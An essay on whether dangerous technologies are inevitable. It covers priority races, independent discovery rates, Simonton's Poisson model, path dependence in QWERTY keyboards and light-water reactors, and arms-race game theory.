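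These switching costs make it expensive to lure scientists away from a dangerous line of research, but also to recruit them into it. A government that wants a new weapon has to pay scientists a great deal or offer them something other than money, such as the chance to help win a war.

### The race for priority

Scientists also compete to be the first to communicate a discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton argued from the 1950s onwards that establishing this priority is their goal, and that their reward is recognition from other scientists. The economist Paula Stephan discusses this in a survey excerpted in Nintil's blog summary of the *Handbook of the Economics of Innovation*. Rewarding priority makes some sense, because scientists' effort is hard to monitor and a second discovery of the same thing adds little. But Stephan thinks calling science a winner-take-all contest is an exaggeration,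 because replication has value and most fields hold many contests at once.

Curiosity and the desire for credit can drive the same experiment, but the desire for credit makes restraint harder. A scientist who is only curious can wait and read about somebody else's result, while one who wants credit usually has to publish before anyone else does. Researchers with misgivings about a discovery therefore still have a reason to announce it, as some physicists found in 1939 when they tried to keep early work on nuclear fission secret.

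Competition for priority may be easier to change than curiosity, because institutions hand out the rewards. Journals, universities and prize committees could refuse credit for work they consider too dangerous. But they would have to act together, because a paper refused by one journal may just go to another.

### Knowing and building

People cannot reject a discovery because of its uses if they don't yet know what those uses are. Hertz could not have given up his work on radio waves to prevent radio-guided missiles, because he had no way to foresee them. Suppose that one in every thousand findings in a field opens the way to a dangerous technology, and that nobody can tell in advance which one. Preventing that technology would mean giving up all thousand findings, or only ten if later work had narrowed the danger to those ten. Curiosity-driven research is therefore the hardest stage to stop,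 and stopping it would sacrifice the largest number of harmless findings.

Turning a finding into a working device is a separate step, and usually a more expensive one. In 1967 a panel advising the US Commerce Department, led by the industrial scientist Robert Charpie, estimated that research and invention make up only 5–10% of the cost of bringing a successful new product to market. The rest goes on engineering, tooling, manufacturing and marketing. This was a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but the Office of Technology Assessment describes a similar pattern in military budgets, where research spending is small compared with development, and the two together are small compared with procurement.

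Developers also have to learn a great deal beyond the original discovery. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that a better weapon typically results from combining 100, 200 or 300 advances, each fairly insignificant alone. For the Minuteman II missile, about 60% of the traced events took place after development started. Officials approved at least three of the 20 systems after receiving assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed, but in all three cases it did not.

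All this gives people more opportunities to say no. By the time development begins, they know roughly what the device is for, and somebody has to approve a large budget and hire many specialists. They can still abandon the project at that point without abandoning the science. But the knowledge remains available, so a government that declines to build the device this year may face the same decision next year, and so may every other government that can afford it.

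### When building is cheap

The argument that people can refuse to build a technology depends heavily on its cost, and some work in biology is now cheap enough to challenge it. In 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments*. They had assembled a live horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial supplier, for about $100,000. The work still required experienced virologists, so money was not the only barrier, but a university laboratory can find that amount without asking a government to approve a new programme.

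Lower costs make restraint harder mainly because more people have to show it. Suppose only five governments can afford to build a device, and each has a 2% chance of building it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them builds it that year is about 10%. If the cost falls until 50,000 laboratories can afford it, the chance rises to 39%, even if each laboratory has only a one in 100,000 chance of building it. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the decisions as independent.) At that rate, the technology would probably arrive within a few years even if almost every laboratory showed restraint.

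A dangerous technology can be easy to design but still hard to build. Fabio Urbina and colleagues, in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), described changing software that normally avoids toxic molecules so that it searched for them instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them. Making them would have required ingredients, equipment and skill in chemistry, and governments can control at least some of those.

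Software leaves a much smaller gap between knowing how to make something and having it, because the instructions are the product. Once someone has written a program that exploits a security flaw, others can copy it for almost nothing. Where building is this cheap, people who want to prevent harm have to control the remaining physical inputs, such as synthetic DNA, or intervene earlier, in research and publication. Scientists can intervene earlier when they already see the danger, as biologists did when they paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. They must identify hazardous work before anyone has finished it, and give up the credit for being first.

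## Independent discovery as evidence of inevitability

A scientist who keeps a dangerous discovery secret achieves little if somebody else makes the same discovery a month later. In the past this would often have happened. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently developed the theory of natural selection. People who believe technology is inevitable conclude from such cases that no particular inventor was necessary, and that if Bell had died in childhood, Gray or someone else would have invented the telephone.

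How far this reasoning applies to technology in general depends on how often inventions have a second, independent inventor, and on whether something that stopped the first inventor would also have stopped the second.

### Lists of famous cases

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the article *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. The list includes the discovery of sunspots, by four astronomers in 1611, and of oxygen, by two chemists in 1774. Robert Merton analysed 264 such cases in 1961. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he called them "multiples" and noted that the idea's own history supported it, since writers had been discovering it independently for well over a century. He suggested that all discoveries are "in principle, potential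 multiples" (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014), which would make a discovery by only one person the exception that needs explaining.

The lists prove that multiple discoveries happen, but not how often. Ogburn and Thomas searched histories of science for discoveries made by more than one person and did not count those made by only one. Their 148 cases therefore don't give a rate, just as a list of 148 pairs of twins wouldn't show what share of births are twin births. The lists are also skewed towards famous discoveries, because historians write mostly about those and rivals are more likely to dispute credit for them.

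The number of multiples also depends on how broadly one describes an invention. The 1922 entry for the steamboat lists five claimants, who built different boats over more than two decades. That is evidence that somebody would put a steam engine in a boat, but not that any particular design was inevitable.

### How often discoveries have a second discoverer

To measure how common multiples are, researchers have to start from all discoveries of some kind, including obscure ones. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. In 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians. 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said this had already happened on their current project. If they were on average halfway through those projects, rivals beat them to a result on about 2.5% of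 projects.

Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, provide better data because they deposit almost every finished structure in a shared database before they publish. This let the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein see when two teams had been working on the same structure. They found multiple discovery for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. A count of new technical terms in evolutionary medicine gives 5.6%, which Clancy thinks is too high because one author can introduce the same term in two papers. He estimates a rate of roughly 2–3% for scientific papers.

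Simultaneous invention seems to be much rarer among patents. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply, so the patent office had to investigate when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these disputes between 1998 and 2014, and inventors filed about 6.3 million successful applications over a comparable period. Even if every dispute involved a true duplicate, the rate would be about 0.02%.

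Clancy also estimates how often people later reinvent patented inventions. In a large sample of American patents, examiners cited about 14% as grounds for rejecting another application over a later ten-year period. At most about 57% of these rejections were serious enough to end the application, which puts a ceiling on the reinvention rate of roughly 8% per decade. Clancy puts little weight on this figure because some rejected applicants may have been adapting an invention they had read about, and some people who could have reinvented something found the existing patent and never applied.

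Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) reports a far higher rate for major inventions. Potter took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other people who had plausibly worked on each one independently. For 105 of them (55%), someone else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. For 72 (38%), someone else had succeeded or nearly succeeded. He excluded clear copying, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanizing rubber, which Hancock apparently began developing only after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. The rate was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions, and it changed little over the period.

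Potter's method avoids the main fault of the older lists because an invention could enter his sample whether or not it had a second inventor. It still relies on his judgment of what counts as a near-success and on incomplete records of who had heard of whose work.

### Why important ideas have more discoverers

The simplest explanation for the gap between 3% and 38% is that more people work on problems they expect to be important. Hill and Stein tested this by predicting how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only information scientists had before they started work. More teams worked on proteins with higher predicted citations. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

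Clancy calculates that if somebody else has a 2–3% chance of making a discovery each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will make it within 20 years. If the annual chance is 10%, the chance that nobody will make it falls to 12%. He concludes that the main lines of science and technology would probably survive the loss of any one contributor, while many of the details would not.

Many people will work on a problem only if they can see that it matters. Clancy therefore thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter is less worried, because his sample includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and multiples were still common. But he did not calculate a separate rate for such discoveries, and he calls his evidence on this point weak. If Clancy is right, a weapon that military planners can already imagine will have many potential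 inventors, but few people may be in a position to make the basic finding it depends on.

### Simonton's model

The psychologist Dean Simonton asked how many discoveries a society would miss if multiples arose by chance. Suppose that many people each have a small chance of making a given discovery, and that on average μ of them succeed. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k discoverers is

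P(k) = μ^k e^(−μ) / k!

| Average number of discoverers (μ) | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Two or more make it | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.89 | 41% | 37% | 22% | 38% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If the number of discoverers per potential discovery follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, 42% of the discoveries people make will be multiples, enough to fill a long list, but people will still miss 37% of the potential discoveries. In *Independent discovery in science and technology*, Simonton (1978) found that a Poisson distribution could account for almost all the variation in the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that the progress of science and technology is "to a large measure indeterminate", and that luck matters too much for the "great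 genius" theory to do any better.

The model can also be used to estimate the chance that somebody else would have made Bell's discovery if Bell had not. Losing one person out of many barely changes the average for everyone else, so the chance is 1 − e^(−μ). This is 63% if μ is 1, and about 59% if μ is 0.89, the value that matches Potter's 38%. If only 2.5% of discoveries are multiples, μ is near 0.05 and the chance is just 5%.

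Simonton's estimate of the share of potential discoveries that nobody makes is an extrapolation, however. The lists contain only multiples, so he has to infer that share from the relative numbers of doubles, triples and so on. The model also fits poorly for discoveries made by many people. If potential discoveries average one discoverer each, a list of 148 multiples should contain fewer than one case with six or more discoverers, but the 1922 list has six such cases, including the telescope and the thermometer.

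In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found the same excess of crowded discoveries in four datasets, including Merton's. This excess is expected if μ varies widely, with a few problems attracting many researchers and most attracting hardly any. Li and colleagues interpret their results as supporting Merton's view that breakthroughs are inevitable, but their data contain only breakthroughs that somebody made. One of their examples, the double-helix structure of DNA, is also a poor case of independent discovery, because James Watson and Francis Crick had seen some of Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data when they proposed it.

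### Rivals who stop early

The measured rates could still be much too low, because researchers who read that someone has solved a problem usually move on to another one. The count of multiples therefore includes only the rivals who finished before they heard the news.

Suppose that after a first discovery, other people would make it independently at a rate of 0.10 per year, but they hear about it after three months. Only about 2.5% of discoveries would then have a recorded second discoverer. Yet if the first discoverer had kept quiet, the chance of rediscovery within 20 years would have been 86%. If the news took a year to spread, the same 2.5% would imply a rate of about 0.025 per year and a 20-year chance of 39%. A low rate of multiple discovery is therefore compatible with a lot of redundancy or fairly little, depending on how fast news travels.

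Publication seems to prevent some duplication. The American patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, which could take years. According to a study Clancy describes, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5–15% when the office began disclosing applications after 18 months.

Historians can also look at discoveries that other scientists did not hear about. Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts Merton's point that other people made them again. Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity in 1865, but few scientists noticed until three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Both cases suggest that important discoveries will be made again, though Mendel's took 35 years. But they are a biased sample, because historians may not know about hidden discoveries that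 nobody repeated.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Two discoveries are evidence of redundancy only if neither led to the other, which can be hard to establish even when everyone involved is still alive. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a smooth flow can do so when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

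Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been working along the same lines. Buckmaster says that by 15 August they had a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours after Buckmaster's. Someone who knew only the dates might count this as simultaneous discovery.

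The two efforts were linked, however. OpenAI says it started on 1 September after hearing rumours that mathematicians had solved two of the institute's prize problems, and later realized the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Both efforts also used smooth forcing, a method two mathematicians in Madrid had developed. Buckmaster says he knew of almost nobody else working on it, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* He had also been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

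OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release. It says it gave the agents every official version of the problem, and that they solved the Euler equations without an outside force, a different result from the pair's. But it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. This may never be settled, because the origins of an AI system's mathematical ideas are hard to trace (Scientific American, 2026).

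Even on OpenAI's account, the discoveries were not fully independent. Even without mathematical details, a rumour that someone has solved a problem suggests that it is solvable and that there is little time left to be first. Without Buckmaster and Alpöge, OpenAI might have started weeks or months later. It would probably have tried eventually, since its new model was already performing better on mathematics than any earlier model. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that the proof would have been found eventually than that it would have been found in September 2026.

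The mathematician Terence Tao warned that a rumour can now trigger a massive AI effort, and that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas as a result. If they do, true duplicates could become more common, because fewer people would find out in time that someone else was ahead.

### Societies that developed apart

Societies with no contact offer a stricter test of independence. Barnett and colleagues, in the Mechanize essay, rely on the similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish. People in the Middle East, China and the Americas also domesticated crops independently, and Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica independently developed writing.

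A list of similarities has the same weakness as a list of multiples, since it leaves out what the societies did not share. The Aztecs had no iron tools, gunpowder or wheeled vehicles. Mesoamericans made small wheeled figures, so they understood the principle, but they had no large animals to pull a cart. The Incas governed millions of people using records on knotted cords, without a script like those of Europe or Mesoamerica. Mesoamericans also had technology that Europeans lacked. They were making rubber balls more than 3,000 years before Goodyear, from trees that did not grow in Europe.

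Timing differed greatly too. Mesopotamians were writing more than 2,000 years before Mesoamericans. Gunpowder seems to have been invented only in China and to have spread from there. Convergence is therefore good evidence that large societies will find ways to feed cities and keep records, but much weaker evidence that they will invent a particular machine or weapon, or do so at a particular time.

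Modern science has also split into separate camps at times. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that American mathematicians barely touched. Clancy recounts how Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, spent 20 years asking colleagues in America about a problem that had stumped him, then found that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on similar problems. Clancy does not know whether either side missed many of the other's most important results. If neither did, the Cold War would fit his view that only the details of discovery are fragile, while its main lines are robust.

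### What the inventors had in common

Merton, who did more than anyone to promote the idea of multiples, thought discoveries become nearly inevitable only once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough capable people are working on the problem. Historians usually know who succeeded but not how many others tried and failed, so they cannot say how many people are enough. Merton warned that if funders support only one or two teams to avoid duplication, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

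Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 teams are working on a device and each has an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If one team gives up, the chance falls only to 62%, but if a government cancels the programme that pays for 16 of them, it falls to 19%. So even when several teams have succeeded at nearly the same time in the past, a cut to shared funding could make discovery much less likely, though one team's refusal might barely change the odds.

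Inventors often work on the same thing at the same time because something has changed for all of them. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, argues that nearly all significant inventions have two or more near-simultaneous inventors, and gives shifts in market demand and cheaper materials as possible reasons. In Hanlon's cotton study, no single British inventor was essential, but most of the surge in patents would probably not have happened without the blockade. Similarly, the two Navier–Stokes efforts both used OpenAI's technology.

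Independent discovery is therefore good evidence that an invention can be made without any one of its inventors, but not that it can be made without the funding, demand or rivalry they all shared. A physicist who refuses to work on a weapon removes one person from the search, while two governments that agree not to build it may remove almost everyone.

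## How early choices lock in a technology

Inventors often find several ways to do the same job. In the 1890s, people who wanted to build a car could power it with steam, electricity or petrol. One option usually drives out most of the others. It may win because it is better or because it got ahead early.

An early lead matters most when a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, and it has several sources. Engineers learn from each unit they build and run, so later ones cost less and fail less often. Manufacturers can spread the cost of a factory over more sales. Compatibility also makes a popular option more useful. For example, a railway that uses the same gauge (the distance between the rails) as its neighbours can run trains on their track. Once many people have trained on a machine, employers have a reason to buy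 it, which gives more people a reason to learn it.

Some technologies, such as hydroelectric power, become more expensive as they spread, because builders use the best dam sites first. An early lead then tends to shrink, and several technologies share the market.

### Arthur's model

The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modeled how two new technologies compete under increasing returns. He published the best-known version in 1989. In the model, people arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Half initially prefer A and half prefer B. Each adoption makes the chosen technology more valuable to everyone who comes later.

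Consider the people who start out preferring B. Let a and b be what they would get from A and B if nobody had adopted either, let s be the value that each earlier adoption adds, and let n_A and n_B be the numbers who have already chosen each. These people choose A when

a + s·n_A > b + s·n_B,

which is the same as

n_A − n_B > (b − a) / s.

Suppose some people prefer B to A by 20 units, and each adoption of a technology makes it worth 2 units more. Once A leads by more than 10 adoptions, even the people who started out preferring B choose A, and B never gains another user. If the people who prefer A feel just as strongly, everyone chooses B once it leads by more than 10.

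The order in which people arrive therefore decides which technology wins. Suppose that 50 of 100 people prefer A and 50 prefer B, and that A's lead first reaches 11 after 21 people who prefer A and 10 who prefer B have arrived. The remaining 69 all choose A, so A ends up with 90 users and B with 10. If the same 100 people had arrived in a different order, with B's lead first reaching 11 at that point instead, B would have ended up with 90 users.

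Until one side wins, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. With these numbers and an unlimited supply of people, one technology is certain to win eventually, after an average of 121 adoptions, and each has a 50% chance. The odds depend on how strong the preferences are. If the people who prefer A did so by only 10 units, B would need a lead of 6 to win, and A's chance would fall to about 35%. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could calculate these odds but could not predict the winner.

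Without increasing returns, the order in which people adopted the technologies would hardly matter. Everyone would keep choosing the one they first preferred, and the market would settle near an even split. Arthur also notes that both technologies can survive if the gains from further adoption eventually run out.

Reversing the outcome becomes more expensive as A's lead grows. When A leads by 11, a subsidy of just over 2 units per person would bring those who prefer B back to B. When A leads by 50, the subsidy would have to exceed 80 units per person.

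The winner can also be the worse technology. In another version of the model, which the economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces in a survey of the field, everyone has the same preferences, but B improves faster than A:

| Previous adoptions | Value of A to the next adopter | Value of B to the next adopter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
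| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second person, who also chooses it, and so on. Nobody ever tries B, although after 90 adoptions it would have been worth far more than A.

This result depends on nobody owning B or looking ahead. A company that owned B and knew the numbers in the table could pay early adopters to choose B. It would have to cover a shortfall of 6 units for the first person and less for each person after that, or about 63 units in total for 20 people, as long as A's supporters did not offer their own subsidies. After that, B would attract people without subsidies, and its owner could charge them for its advantage over A.

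### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the standard typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David used it to argue that economists need history. David's account starts with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter jammed when neighbouring typebars (the metal arms that carry the letters) collided. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the collisions. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and made the last changes to the layout. Sales were poor, and by the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States.

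By then, other inventors had built typewriters without typebars. Some of these used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typebar-free machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David's explanation is that touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s, was first taught on Remington's layout. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and students wanted to learn the layout that offices had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new layout, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. David concluded that the industry had settled too early on "the wrong system". His main evidence was the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s seemed to show that typists who switched to it would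 repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis replied that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. They retold their case for a general audience in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). They eventually found the Navy report on retraining typists, which was held by a group that promoted the Dvorak keyboard. In the Navy's experiment, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak became 75% faster, while 18 who received more training on QWERTY became only 28% faster. But the report measured the two groups' progress differently, which made the QWERTY gains look smaller. According to a later researcher, Dvorak himself had run the experiment, and he owned the keyboard's patent.

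A government test in the 1950s gave the opposite result. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new keyboard. They then improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists who were also given extra practice. The samples were small, but the test compared the options an employer actually had.

Liebowitz and Margolis also showed that typists on rival keyboards won speed contests in the 1880s, so a lack of tested competitors cannot explain QWERTY's success. Puffert points out that this does not answer David's main argument, which was about who taught touch typing and on which machines. Manufacturers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but Liebowitz and Margolis gave no evidence that any did so in the crucial years.

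QWERTY was also less accidental than it may seem. In *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, Kay tested the layout on Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. Letters on neighbouring typebars followed each other only about once every 1,000 words. With the Dvorak layout on the same machine, this would have happened 16 times as often. Sholes had therefore solved his problem very well. This is compatible with David's account, in which the layout stayed in use after the problem had gone.

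Estimates of the Dvorak keyboard's advantage over QWERTY are modest. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put it at 2–6%, and the design expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. Gains of that size would rarely justify retraining an experienced typist.

### Three degrees of path dependence

The debate over keyboards became a debate about what counts as a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. The third involves an avoidable error, in which people knew of a better option, could have adopted it at a cost below the benefit, and still failed to do so.

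Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence conflicts with standard economics, and they doubt it is common. If a better option exists and people know about it, somebody can usually make money by organizing the switch, as the owner of B could in Arthur's model.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that this sets an almost impossible test. If everyone knew they would gain from switching, even after paying all the costs, rational people would soon switch. He defines lock-in as a stable situation, good or bad, that people cannot leave without some outside change. He also argues that the early choice may itself have created the cost of escape, and that people might have avoided that cost.

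Suppose a country has chosen a reactor design that will cost it $10 billion more than an alternative would have, and switching now would cost $15 billion. Keeping the design is sensible because switching would cost more than it saves. But at the start, it would have been worth paying up to $10 billion to choose the alternative, and that is the relevant comparison for someone deciding how to develop a new technology.

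British coal wagons come closer to the third degree than QWERTY does. Puffert reports Peter Scott's finding that replacing Britain's small, old-fashioned wagons with larger ones would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and many belonged to coal mines, which were legally entitled to compensation. The small wagons survived until the government nationalized both industries after the Second World War. Whether this was an avoidable error depends on what it would have cost to change the law sooner, which Scott did not estimate.

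Both sides accept that early choices can persist for a long time, that switching can cost more than it is worth, and that persistence alone does not prove a technology inferior. They disagree about how often markets settle on a clearly worse option that people could have avoided.

### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a more consequential case than typing. Most reactors need a moderator, which slows the neutrons that split uranium atoms, and all need a coolant to carry away the heat. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Its main rivals used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or graphite cooled by gas. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water came to dominate largely because the US Navy had chosen it for submarines.

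In the early 1950s engineers did not know which reactor design would produce the cheapest electricity. A 1954 summary of American studies put two light-water designs at 6.4 and 6.8 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, a fast breeder reactor at 6.5 and a sodium-graphite reactor at 10.3. Its author warned that even the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive might be within the margin of uncertainty. Outside the United States, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to lead. John Lindberg explains in Nuclear Engineering International that gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors could be refueled while running, which suited governments that wanted plutonium for bombs.

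Diesel engines need air, so the Navy needed another source of power for submarines that could stay submerged for long periods. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, chose light-water reactors before his studies of the other designs were complete. The Navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf*, but it was less reliable.

Rickover's programme then produced America's first large civilian nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. He had been developing a reactor for an aircraft carrier, and when that project was in danger, he proposed a power station as a fallback. The Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw American nuclear research, wanted more research first but was overruled. According to Puffert's summary of Cowan, the government cared more about demonstrating a peaceful use of the atom during the Cold War than about finding the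 most efficient design.

By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. The two main contractors, Westinghouse and General Electric, had also finished or started eight power reactors in America and Europe. They then offered to build power stations at a fixed price and cover any overruns themselves. General Electric promised that its Oyster Creek plant, announced in 1963, would produce electricity for 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60% less than the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965.

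Much of this demand rested on expectations. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had operated for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, but the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. American subsidies helped the design abroad because they covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States. American utilities and European buyers also took reassurance from each other's orders. France had hoped to sell its gas-graphite reactor across Europe but eventually gave it up for light water.

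Experience widened the lead of light-water reactors. One study that Cowan cites estimates that completing the first plant reduced the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second reduced it by another 4%. Regulators also gained experience with light-water reactors. Lindberg argues that American safety rules, which developed alongside these reactors, now make other designs harder to license.

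The evidence that the Navy's choice influenced the outcome is much stronger than the evidence that a better design lost. Cowan considers light water inferior, and heavy-water reactors had performed better on average up to 1987. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors, after a difficult start, were also more reliable than other types from the mid-1980s. But the performance figures do not account for differences in regulation, and light water looks much better when each country's average is given equal weight, though still not as good as heavy water. Whether a better design lost depends mainly on how good the rivals would have become with the same investment, which no data can show directly.

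The choice affected safety as well as cost. Light-water reactors produce a lot of power from a small core, which is useful in a submarine. But the core stays hot after shutdown and can melt within hours if cooling fails, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Some gas-cooled designs heat up much more slowly, but they have other dangers. An air-cooled reactor at Windscale in Britain caught fire in 1957. Lindberg expects that people who lost confidence in light-water reactors would be more likely to abandon nuclear power, as some countries have, than to switch to another type.

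### How different technology could have been

Clancy asks how far this reasoning extends to technology as a whole. He starts with a thought experiment by the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Gould thought a small early change would send evolution in a radically different direction.

Clancy first argues that technology is similar. Inventions are largely combinations of existing parts and ideas, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. The 40 or so keys of a typewriter can be arranged in about 8 × 10^47 ways, and a set of just 100 components has more than 10^30 subsets. People have explored a tiny part of this space, and not very systematically. A few of the options they find get an early lead, often by chance, and then attract most of the further work. The separate scientific communities of the Cold War suggest that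 even people with the same starting knowledge can end up exploring different things.

He then gives reasons to think the differences would be limited. There may be a huge number of possible technologies but only a small number of useful ones, in which case inventors who start in different places will keep arriving at the same ones. The regularities of nature are the same everywhere, and people can probably discover them by many routes. Inventors can also look ahead, whereas evolution has to build on whatever works now. An engineer can consider a distant possibility and dismiss it without building it.

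Clancy therefore considers path dependence strong but limited, so he expects the major families of technology to appear eventually, even if their timing, order and details differ. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, and, as with the telegraph, it is easier to defend when the families are defined broadly. For example, it is much safer to predict that people will generate electricity from nuclear fission than that they will build light-water reactors.

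### What an early lead can change

Path dependence is a stronger objection to claims that a technology's form or date was inevitable than to claims that it would arrive eventually. In Arthur's model, chance decides whether technology A or B prevails, but everyone has to adopt one of them, so the model cannot show whether people could have refused both.

Two designs for a dangerous technology may do the same job but differ in how badly they fail, how easily someone can turn them into weapons, or how well outsiders can inspect them. A buyer or regulator may be able to choose between them cheaply while both are still experimental. Later, changing the design can mean replacing equipment, retraining staff and rewriting the rules.

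A chance lead can also bring forward or hold back a whole line of research. The Navy's demand for submarines gave civilian nuclear power years of engineering that electricity companies had not paid for, much as video game sales later funded the graphics chips used in AI. Petrol cars, by contrast, held back their rivals. Arthur suggests that petrol gained its decisive advantage in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. Manufacturers then invested in petrol, so steam and electric cars received much less development for decades.

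The return of the electric car shows that this kind of delay can end. Lindberg cites three ways out of lock-in: a crisis in the dominant technology, new regulation, and a niche market in which a rival can develop. A dangerous technology that lost out to a safer one could come back by any of these routes, so lock-in can make it less likely to arrive for a long time without ruling it out.

Early intervention also has a serious weakness, because people know least about a technology when it is easiest to change. David argues that the pioneers in most of these cases, including light-water reactors, acted deliberately but did not foresee the larger systems that others would build around their work. He advises governments to keep options open for longer and pay for better information instead of trying to pick the winner. That means accepting a delay, which is hard for a government that believes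 a rival is about to get ahead. The Atomic Energy Commission asked for more research before Shippingport and did not get it.

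## How rivalry drives dangerous development

Arms races often grow out of what political scientists call the security dilemma, which can arise even when neither side wants a war. When one state makes itself safer, it tends to make others less safe, so they arm in response, and the first state may end up no safer than before.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. A coastal fort can't be used to invade another country, so building one hardly alarms the neighbours. A long-range missile is harder to interpret because its owner could use it to deter an attack or to start one.

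### Two kinds of race

People often assume that every arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building a weapon whether or not the other side builds one. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to build a weapon. The table scores the results for each country from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
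| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by refraining. A therefore builds in either case, and so does B, although both would have preferred that neither build. Trust does not help, because A would build even if it were certain that B would not.

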